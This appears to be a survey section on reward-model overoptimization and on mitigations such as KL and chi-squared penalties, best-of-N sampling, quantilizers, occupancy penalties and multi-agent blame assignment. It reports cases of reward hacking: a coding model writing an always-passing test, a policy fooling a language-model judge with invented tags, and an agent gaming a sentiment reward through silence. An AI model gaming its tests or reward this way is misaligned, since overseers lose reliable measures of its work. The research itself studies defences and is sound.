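Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI made the earliest careful measurements of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences, then optimized language models against these proxies.

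True reward rose at first and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, true reward followed

d(a − b × d) when picking the best of n answers

d(a − b × log d) with reinforcement learning

If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the first curve peaks at 6.25 nats and returns to zero at 25. Gao and colleagues chose this curve from data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models made the later decline smaller.

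Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from training, but true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same. The larger policy did not exploit the proxy more, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

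Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved, but at any given distance the true reward was no higher than without a penalty, while the proxy reward was higher. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so a safe limit on divergence for one method may not suit another.

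*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

Kwa and colleagues note that their results make this decline puzzling. If open reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of true value, true reward should keep rising. They think the errors probably depend on true value, but OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier-tailed errors.

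The amount of human feedback also limits how far optimization can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With a divergence budget of K nats and M comparisons between answers, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

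where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 1,000, the data support a budget of about 7.6 nats. Ten times as much data raises this to only 9.9. They tested the square-root-of-logarithm form with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained between 97% and 99% of the variation. The assumption of normal rewards excludes heavy-tailed true rewards, so the bound doesn't apply to those.

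### Staying close to an imitation

In the cases so far, the reference policy has been trustworthy and the errors have been in the reward. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask what happens when the reference is only a learned imitation of people the developers trust.

Keeping an agent close to an imitator doesn't keep it close to the people being imitated, even when the imitator is close to them. Suppose the people would never take some action, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in a million. The imitator is still extremely close to the people, in the sense that it predicts their actions well. An agent that takes the action one time in a hundred is within 0.082 nats of the imitator, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

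The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program predicts that people will behave as they always have. Another predicts that they will do so until some event that has never happened before, and from then on will do whatever earns the most reward. Both programs fit the past equally well, so the imitator gives the first more weight only because it is shorter.

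If the switch adds 30 bits to the program, the second program has at least about 2⁻³⁰ of the weight of the first. An agent that waits for the event and then pursues reward therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about 30 bits (21 nats) in total over the rest of its life, however long that is. The bound is smallest when both the event and the reward are simple to describe.

A weak agent may never find such a policy, but a stronger one could. The penalty therefore constrains the agent less as its search improves, even though the imitator and the budget stay the same. More training data for the imitator helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The danger also depends on the assumption that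 policies with nearly maximal reward are harmful, for example because the agent takes control of its own reward.

To test part of this argument, they had an agent play a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral-8x7B playing the student. A sentiment classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation. They used a fixed budget because an ordinary penalty either stopped the agent from learning or became negligible once the agent found a high-reward strategy.

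The agent learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence leaves room for many replies. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once a transcript contained several silences, Mixtral also assigned high probability to more. With 20 nats of divergence, the agent could establish silence firmly and also drop blank lines to fit in more replies, but with 10 nats it only partly succeeded.

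A budget of 10 nats allows for behaviour as rare as one teacher in 22,000 would show. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that many real teachers would stay silent through remarks like the student's, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. With the same total budget, longer conversations had a lower divergence per token but at least as large a share of empty replies, so developers should track the total. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred Mixtral's own teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons.

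The experiment had only three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which was discarded because the agent hadn't learned enough. It shows that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour while incurring a small KL penalty, but it doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing behaviour is simple in general.

The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of the most plausible descriptions of the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three descriptions give an action probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. As long as the true description is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. Any agent within a KL budget of the imitator is then within the same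 budget of the people.

The imitator needs help less often as it learns. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of it, and staying close to human behaviour would limit what a superhuman system could achieve.

### Training without the penalty

Many developers now train reasoning models without any KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, drops it because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. *DAPO* also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks whether the final answer is correct, which removes the errors that the penalty was meant to contain. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the penalty, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability.

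A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on school mathematics problems, and either a rule or another language model judged whether its answers were correct. The table gives its accuracy on test problems.

| Training | Rule | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty made a very large difference with the judge but almost none with the rule. Without a penalty, a smaller model produced answers full of brackets and invented tags that fooled the judge. The gradient penalty in the last row, the paper's own method, steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when the model's parameters change slightly, on the theory that a reward model's errors tend to form narrow peaks. The paper acknowledges that the method could favour errors that form a broad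 plateau.

Other results without the penalty vary. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it raised average accuracy on mathematics problems only from 53.4% to 54.0%. In *APO* (2025), a model that reasons about images learned faster without the penalty, but later got worse and lost some of its general abilities. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the penalty, and a weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The penalty can thus help stabilize training even when it is far too weak to restrain reward hacking.

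A stronger penalty can also prevent hacking by preventing learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on programming tasks could cheat by writing its own test function that always passed. Without a penalty, it cheated in 49.8% of responses to one kind of prompt. Raising the KL weight suppressed the cheating but also kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's.

The formula for the best policy also doesn't reliably predict what training will produce. It implies that two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. Suppose the reference gives the right answer 30% of the time and, 10% of the time, a wrong answer that the checker also accepts. The best policy gives them in a ratio of three to one at every β, so hacking would make up the same share of accepted answers as before training.

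*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested this prediction on a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems without a KL term. The checker accepted one wrong answer to each problem. Before training, these wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers. When the wrong answer was different for each problem, training cut that share to 2.5%. When it was the same for all 64 problems, the share after training averaged 16%, though individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%.

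The problems share the model's parameters, so training on one affects the others. A wrong answer that the checker accepts on one problem and rejects on the other 63 becomes less likely everywhere, while training on each problem reinforces a wrong answer that the checker accepts on all 64. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, this difference disappeared. Tripling the size of the training steps raised the share of hacks that used the universally accepted answer by an average of 60 percentage points.

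## Penalties that keep their guarantee as search grows

Some penalties and sampling rules cap how much more often a system can give a rare answer than its reference policy does. This cap is much tighter than the KL penalty's, so the guarantees it gives hold for any amount of search. These guarantees are only as good as the reference policy, and the cap also keeps the system away from good answers that the reference policy almost never gives.

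### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N answers from a reference model, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. The program doesn't train anything, so N directly measures how much it searches.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how far this method can fall short of a better comparison policy. Once N is large enough, the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times

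R × C × log(R/ε) / N + ε√N

R is the highest possible reward, and ε is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the reference model's answers. C, the *coverage*, is the average factor by which the comparison policy raises the probability of the answers it gives. If the comparison policy gives only good answers, and the reference model gives a good answer one time in ten, C is 10.

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates. The chance of drawing a given answer in N tries is at most N times the chance of drawing it in one, so best-of-N can multiply an answer's probability by at most N. The average squared error can therefore rise from ε² to at most Nε², and the average error is at most the square root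 of that, ε√N.

For example, suppose one answer in 10,000 is nonsense worth 0, but the reward model scores it 1. One answer in ten is good and the rest are ordinary, and the reward model correctly scores these 0.9 and 0.5. The typical error ε is only 0.01.

| N | Chance of returning nonsense | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.81 |
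| 10,000 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Capping N limits how far the program can move from the reference model, but it also limits how many answers the program can examine. If good answers came up only once in a thousand tries, the program would need thousands of samples to find one reliably, and with that many samples it would often return nonsense. The best N also differs from prompt to prompt, and nobody knows it in advance.

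Huang and colleagues prove that even with the best choice of N, the shortfall can scale as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method keeps it proportional to ε. Ignoring constants and coverage, an error ε of 0.001 gives a shortfall of 0.01 in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

The added benefit of increasing N also shrinks quickly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if true rewards follow a normal distribution, even perfect selection among N samples gains at most √(2 log N) standard deviations. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises this limit from 3.0 to 4.3, while ε√N grows tenfold.

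### Chi-squared divergence

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on *chi-squared divergence*. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref, this is

χ² = ½ × (Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1)

Some papers leave out the ½. Suppose again that a model raises an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred. That answer contributes 0.01² / 0.000001 = 100 to the sum, and the other answers add about 0.98. Subtracting 1 and halving gives a chi-squared divergence of about 50, compared with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. If the answer had started at one in a trillion, the KL divergence would still be only 0.22 nats, but the chi-squared divergence would be 50 million.

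Chi-squared divergence also limits the damage from reward-model errors directly. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on the new policy's answers is at most

ε × √(1 + 2χ²)

The same inequality, applied to the reward itself, shows that the average proxy reward can rise by at most its standard deviation times √(2χ²). This limit covers many of the heavy-tailed rewards for which the KL penalty fails, but not those with tails so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite. Under the earlier power law, raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 to 1% takes only 0.15 nats of KL divergence but a chi-squared divergence of about 50,000. Getting the same gain from more extreme rewards takes even more chi-squared divergence.

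The policy that maximizes average reward minus β × χ² is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max((r(y) − τ)/β, 0)

where r(y) is the reward-model score and τ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that scores below τ gets a probability of zero. Above τ, the multiplier rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially.

If scores have a fixed range, the multiplier has a maximum. The threshold can't be more than β below the lowest possible score, because every multiplier would then exceed 1 and the probabilities would add up to more than 1. So no answer's probability can rise by a factor of more than

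1 + (highest score − lowest score)/β

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) uses a version of this policy and clips the reward model's scores to a fixed range.

With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is at most 11, so the probability of a one-in-a-million answer stays below about one in 90,000. In the example with the nonsense answers, the policy with β = 0.04 returns a good answer 99.9% of the time and nonsense about once in 800 tries. Its average true reward is 0.90, slightly higher than that of best-of-N at N = 100.

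### Searching longer for the same target

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from approximately this policy without training a model. The name refers to the principle of being pessimistic where the reward model is least certain, which here means on rare answers.

1. Draw N answers from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the threshold τ at which the average multiplier over these answers is 1.
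3. Work out M, the multiplier that an answer with the highest possible score would get.
4. Draw up to N more answers, one at a time, and accept each with a probability equal to its multiplier divided by M. Return the first answer accepted.
5. If the program accepts none of them, draw one more answer and return it whatever its score.

Suppose the first step gives scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 0.1. The threshold is 0.5, because the multipliers 0, 0, 1 and 3 average 1. The highest possible score is 1, so M is 5. The program rejects any answer that scores 0.2 or 0.4. It has a 0.2 probability of accepting an answer that scores 0.6, and a 0.6 probability of accepting one that scores 0.8.

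A larger N improves the estimate of the threshold and makes the program less likely to run out of answers, but β alone sets the policy the program tries to sample from. The program needs roughly R/β samples, times a logarithmic factor. Sampling from the best KL-penalized policy in the same way could take about e^(R/β) samples, which for R = 1 and β = 0.1 is 22,000 instead of a few dozen.

With enough samples, the shortfall is at most a constant times

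ε√C + βC + ε²/β

If β is too large, the policy stays so close to the reference that it misses good answers, and the second term dominates. If β is too small, the reward model's errors dominate through the third term. The best choice, β = ε/√C, makes all three terms equal, and the total then matches, up to a constant, the best that any algorithm can guarantee. A designer usually doesn't know ε or C, so they still have to tune β.

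Huang and colleagues call the algorithm *scaling-monotonic*, meaning that for a fixed β, its guarantee holds for every large enough N. They add that if the algorithm does better than its guarantee at first, more samples may lower its measured performance, but never below the guarantee. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) defines the property formally, and also requires the shortfall to become arbitrarily small when the reward model is accurate and N is large. It proves that neither best-of-N nor majority voting has the property, because each can have a constant shortfall even as N goes to infinity.

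### What happened in the experiments

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry parts of a general-knowledge benchmark (MMLU). They generated about 20,000 answers to each prompt and drew smaller samples from these. On GSM8K with OASST, their smallest reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, even though the reward-model scores of its answers kept rising. With InferenceTimePessimism, accuracy rose steadily, and the scores eventually stopped rising.

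The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the reference model, Phi-3-Mini, when the program could draw up to 8,192 answers. The reward models had between 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Task and method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | Armo-RM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| GSM8K, pessimism | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
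| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MATH, best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH, pessimism | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other tasks, so the only clear difference is on GSM8K with OASST. The comparison also favours the new algorithm, because Huang and colleagues chose its best β but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. The results show that the algorithm protects against too much search, which matters most with a poor reward model, but not that it beats a well-tuned best-of-N. Huang and colleagues expected little difference on these tasks, because in their theory best-of-N with the right N is nearly optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

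*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that average true reward is often the wrong measure, because developers train reward models on comparisons between answers and usually judge language models by how often people prefer their answers. For this measure, called the *win rate*, the paper proves that best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and that the chi-squared method can do much worse than the best alternative. But a disastrous answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as a single loss in the win rate, so these results give little information about rare, severe harm.

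Best-of-N can still go wrong at large N under this measure. To fix this, Sriraman and Block propose a penalty that is zero until an answer's probability exceeds M times its probability under the reference model. Above that limit, no reward can outweigh the penalty. The best policy under this penalty samples from the reference model's top 1/M of answers, as ranked by the reward model. In practice, the program draws N answers and returns one at random from the best N/M. With M = 20 and N = 1,000, it picks at random from the top 50. The bound now multiplies the reward model's errors by M, rather than by N as it does for best-of-N, so drawing more answers doesn't weaken the bound.

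### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this kind of policy for AI agents in a 2016 workshop paper. A *quantilizer* starts with a trusted distribution D over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of the distribution. If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the distribution includes.

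The bound on harm takes two steps to prove. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a.

1. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest by 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
2. Let c(a) be the expected harm from action a, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

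The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. MIRI's summary of the proposal, *New paper* (2015), gives this factor as 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer. Greater intelligence can change the ranking of the actions, but the bound holds for any ranking. The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is or put it in the utility function.

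Taylor also showed that the quantilizer is the best strategy with this guarantee. The bound must hold for every possible kind of harm, including harm that comes entirely from a single action. A strategy can therefore take any given action at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. It gets the most utility within these limits by taking the best action as often as allowed, then the next best, and so on, which is what a quantilizer does.

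Harm can still rise as search improves, until it reaches the ceiling. In the nonsense-answer example, a 0.1-quantilizer with a useless ranking returns nonsense once in 10,000 tries. If its ranking always picks out the highest scores, it returns nonsense once in 1,000 tries, and better search cannot raise that rate. Under a KL penalty or best-of-N, nonsense could become almost certain.

The bound also covers building other agents, as long as the trusted distribution covers the decision to build them. If one in a million human plans would involve building a dangerous maximizer, a 0.01-quantilizer that chooses among whole plans would pick such a plan at most once in 10,000 times. The subagents defeated the side-effect penalties by keeping the first agent's measured abilities low, but the quantilizer's bound limits the probability of building a subagent at all, whatever the subagent does afterwards.

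### What a quantilizer gives up

*Explained simply quantilizers* describes quantilization as trading some capability for greater safety. How much capability is lost depends on how useful the best ordinary actions are. If the utilities of ordinary actions follow a normal distribution and the ranking is perfect, a 0.1-quantilizer averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean of the trusted distribution, a 0.01-quantilizer 2.67 and a 0.0001-quantilizer 3.96. Going from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds about 1.3 standard deviations but raises the ceiling on harm a hundredfold. If a task needs an idea that people would have once in a billion tries, a 0.01-quantilizer finds it at most once in ten million tries.

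The guarantee also requires a very safe starting point. If the trusted distribution causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. If the trusted distribution causes one in every hundred decisions, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. *When to use quantilization* argues for relying on such a distribution because people who write a reward function may forget some possible failures, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This argument is less convincing where people already do serious harm without noticing.

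MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an agent quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1, and a disaster requires a particular unusual action on each of ten steps. Each action can become ten times more likely, so the whole sequence can become ten billion times more likely. If the agent quantilizes over entire plans instead, the disaster can become at most ten times more likely, but the agent selects from the top tenth only once rather than at every step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the approach to problems with many steps by adding a penalty term to the reward. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary optimization.

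### Penalizing where an agent ends up

In problems with many steps, small changes in an agent's actions can also add up. Suppose a trusted policy moves left or right with equal probability, and a new policy moves right 55% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats per step. But after 1,000 steps, the new policy is on average 100 places to the right, more than three times as far as the trusted policy typically wanders.

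Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found this problem in a simulator for treating diabetes. The proxy reward included the cost of insulin, and a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize differences from the reference policy in *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action.

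Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. In a traffic simulator, for example, faster average speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. But a policy that maximizes average speed makes its cars block the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway can move freely. They call it reward hacking when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy.

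Their main theorem covers any policy that stays within the states and actions that the reference policy sometimes visits:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of reward under that policy. χ² is the divergence between occupancy measures, without the factor of ½. If r = 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1.5, the true gain is at least 0.33. If χ² rises to 4 and the other values stay the same, the bound drops to −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the reference.

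Subtracting √χ² from the proxy reward, with the right weight, makes an agent's score a lower bound on its true gain (up to scaling). The reference policy scores zero, so an agent that maximizes the bound must score at least zero, and its true reward can't be lower than the reference policy's. A stronger search can only raise the bound. However, the designer must know r, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards, to set the weight, and must measure the divergence accurately. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give such a bound in general.

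They tested the penalties in five environments and used a separate network to estimate the divergence between occupancy measures. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty weight.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
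| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Because the language model answers in a single turn, penalizing its actions is equivalent to penalizing its occupancy. In the glucose simulator, nearly all the improvement came from penalizing occupancy instead of actions, since a KL penalty on occupancy already scored −48.9. In the gridworld, most of the improvement came from using chi-squared divergence instead of KL, since a KL penalty on occupancy scored only 6.86. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty weights using the true reward, which a designer could not do in practice.

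In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found a weakness in how the method estimates divergence. The network that makes the estimate was trained too little, so some policies still went to states that the reference policy never visits, where the theorem no longer applies. Training the network longer greatly reduced this. They also trained policies against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation, which improved worst-case results while keeping true reward competitive.

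Even an exact penalty may leave no room for improvement. Suppose the reference policy earns a proxy reward of 0, a good policy earns 5 at a distance of 5 from the reference, and a hacking policy earns 10 at a distance of 6. The good policy beats the reference only if the penalty weight is below 1, and beats the hacking policy only if the weight is above 5, so no weight makes the good policy the best of the three. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for this problem in four gridworlds, using ten training runs for each.

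They checked whether any weight would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both the safe reference and a hacking policy. With chi-squared divergence and one way of turning the trained agents into policies, such a weight existed for every run in one world and for no runs in the other three. With another way, it existed for between 0% and 60% of runs, depending on the world. The test compares only three policies, so another policy might still improve on the reference. These results don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that the agent does no worse than the reference.

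A weak reference policy makes this guarantee less useful. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tested their method against Laidlaw and colleagues' best-performing penalties in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments. The method compares the agent's behaviour with the reference policy's and uses simulated human preferences to correct the proxy reward. It outperformed the penalties, and it outperformed the reference policy in all four environments. But it had information about the true reward that the penalties lacked, so the comparison shows the value of correcting the reward more than any fault in the penalties.

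## Combining a penalty across several agents or several evaluators

Dividing the same harm among more agents can lower the total penalty, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on how fast the penalty grows with harm. Adding evaluators can make a penalty stricter, but it does little about errors they all share.

### Splitting a harm

Suppose one agent does harm h and incurs a penalty f(h). If n agents each do h/n instead, the total penalty is n × f(h/n). A quadratic penalty then totals n × (h/n)² = h²/n, a linear penalty still totals h, and a square-root penalty totals n × √(h/n) = √n × √h. The table shows the totals when a harm of 100 is split this way.

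| Agents | Harm by each | Quadratic | Linear | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 4 | 25 | 2,500 | 100 | 20 |
| 25 | 4 | 400 | 100 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

More generally, if a penalty is zero at zero harm, splitting the harm among several agents never raises the total penalty when the penalty is convex, meaning each extra unit of harm adds at least as much penalty as the one before. Splitting never lowers the total when the penalty is concave, meaning each extra unit adds no more than the one before. A system that divides a job among many robots and adds up their penalties would therefore spread the harm across them under a quadratic penalty and concentrate it in one robot under a square-root penalty.

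The shape also matters when each agent decides for itself. Suppose each unit of harm earns an agent a reward of 1. Under a quadratic penalty with λ = 0.05, an agent does best by stopping at 10 units, because each further unit adds more penalty than reward. Ten such agents do 100 units of harm in total. A linear penalty with λ above 1 deters every agent, however many there are. A square-root penalty with λ = 10 deters any agent that can do at most 100 units of harm, but an agent that can do 400 units earns a reward of 400 for a penalty of 200, a net gain of 200.

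A penalty that is zero up to a threshold and rises after that is convex. Suppose a river can absorb 10 units of waste a day, and a designer lets each of two factories discharge 5 without penalty. If eight more factories open under the same rule and each of the ten discharges 4 units a day, none incurs a penalty and the river receives 40. Setting each threshold at 10/n, where n is the number of factories or agents, would prevent this, but the designer has to know n, and an agent can change n by building subagents.

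The designer could instead apply the penalty to the total harm, so that splitting the harm among agents makes no difference. Somebody then has to measure the total and decide how much of the penalty each agent bears. If n agents equally share a linear penalty of λ per unit of harm, each additional unit adds only λ/n to the penalty of the agent that causes it. With λ = 2 and ten agents, that is 0.2, so an agent comes out ahead whenever it gains more than 0.2 per unit of harm. Applying the full joint penalty to every agent restores the deterrent, although the individual penalties then add up to n times the joint penalty.

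### Harms that no agent causes alone

Some harms don't divide into individual shares. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) noted that research on side effects had studied single agents, and raised groups of agents as a further problem. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) proves that every component of a system can pass its own check on every decision while the system breaks a collective rule. Its example is lending. Suppose two groups of applicants have the same true creditworthiness, averaging 700, but lenders know less about one group. If a lender subtracts 10 points for uncertainty from the better-known group's scores and 30 from the other's, the averages become 690 and 670. A cut-off of 680 then treats equal adjusted scores equally but approves far more people from the better-known group.

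*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a similar result for agents that can send each other numbers. The paper calls an agent safe if the agent never requests a program from a dangerous set, and it constructs pairs of agents that are each safe alone on every input but unsafe together. If the agents' resources are finite, checking n agents may take Nⁿ steps, where N depends on the resource limits. If N is 1,000, checking two agents could take a million steps and checking three could take a billion.

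*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) tests a way to reduce such harms. In one of its simulated worlds, warehouse robots carry shelves to a counter and back. One robot with a large shelf in a narrow corridor causes little trouble, but several at once block the way for human workers. The robots first plan their own tasks without considering possible blockages. A central monitor with access to the joint penalty then divides it among them, and they plan again. Each robot's task still comes first, so some side effects may remain.

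The joint penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, because an eleventh robot hardly worsens a corridor that ten already block. In the simplest version, the penalty is 2.40 for ten robots and 2.48 for eleven. As with a cap, so small an increase does little to deter the next robot.

To divide the penalty, the monitor works out how far each robot could have lowered it, for example by carrying a smaller shelf while everything else stayed the same. Simply making each robot pay for that difference can fail. If two robots are enough to block a corridor and three are in it, no robot can clear it alone, so each would pay nothing. Rustagi and Saisubramanian instead give each robot a blame score of

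½ × (highest possible joint penalty + the reduction this robot could have made)

plus a tiny constant, and divide the joint penalty in proportion to the scores. The three robots would then pay a third each. The drawback is that robots with no part in the harm also pay. Suppose the joint penalty is at its maximum of 10, two robots could each have reduced it by 6, and a third could have done nothing about it. Their scores are 8, 8 and 5, so they pay about 3.8, 3.8 and 2.4.

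The method reduced side effects more than the alternatives did in simulations with 25 to 100 agents, set in the warehouse, a kitchen and a seabed with coral. This held even when only the half of the agents with the most blame changed their plans. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also used two real robots to test a version that predicts penalties for unfamiliar situations. The robots carried imaginary chemical samples across a floor map where they could not avoid harmful states entirely.

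| Method | Share of states with side effects |
|---|---|
| Ignoring side effects | 40.3% |
| Paying for the difference each robot makes | 38.9% |
| Adding consideration for others to each robot's reward | 46.8% |
| Blame scores with prediction | 10.3% |

The third method did worse than ignoring side effects. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute this to smaller joint penalties when there are few agents, which made each robot less cautious. So a poorly divided penalty may be worse than none, though one test with two robots is weak evidence for this. All the methods relied on a monitor that could already identify which combinations of actions were harmful.

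### Capable agents acting for different people

Agents can also serve their own users perfectly and still produce a bad result for the group. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which several people, called principals, each have one agent acting for them.

Their example has two self-driving cars. Suppose both passengers value the motorway at 6 and the coast road at 2. If both cars take the same road, congestion costs each passenger 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and the passengers get 3 each. If one car took the coast road instead, the passengers would get an average of 4. Better route planning wouldn't help, because each car already makes the best choice for its own passenger.

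Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each with a maximum of 1:

- *Individual alignment* is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's, from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones.
- *Individual capability* is how much of the available range an agent achieves, given what the others do. If its options are worth between 2 and 12 and it gets 10, this is 0.8.
- *Collective alignment* is how closely the agents' preferences match the welfare of the group.
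- *Collective capability* is how much the agents gain by working together, as a share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome.

In the example, both cars have perfect individual alignment and capability, but their collective capability is 0. Taking turns on the coast road would close the whole gap.

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average welfare can fall below its maximum. The shortfall is at most

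misalignment + r × [individual mistakes + (1 − collective capability) × gap] + miscalibration

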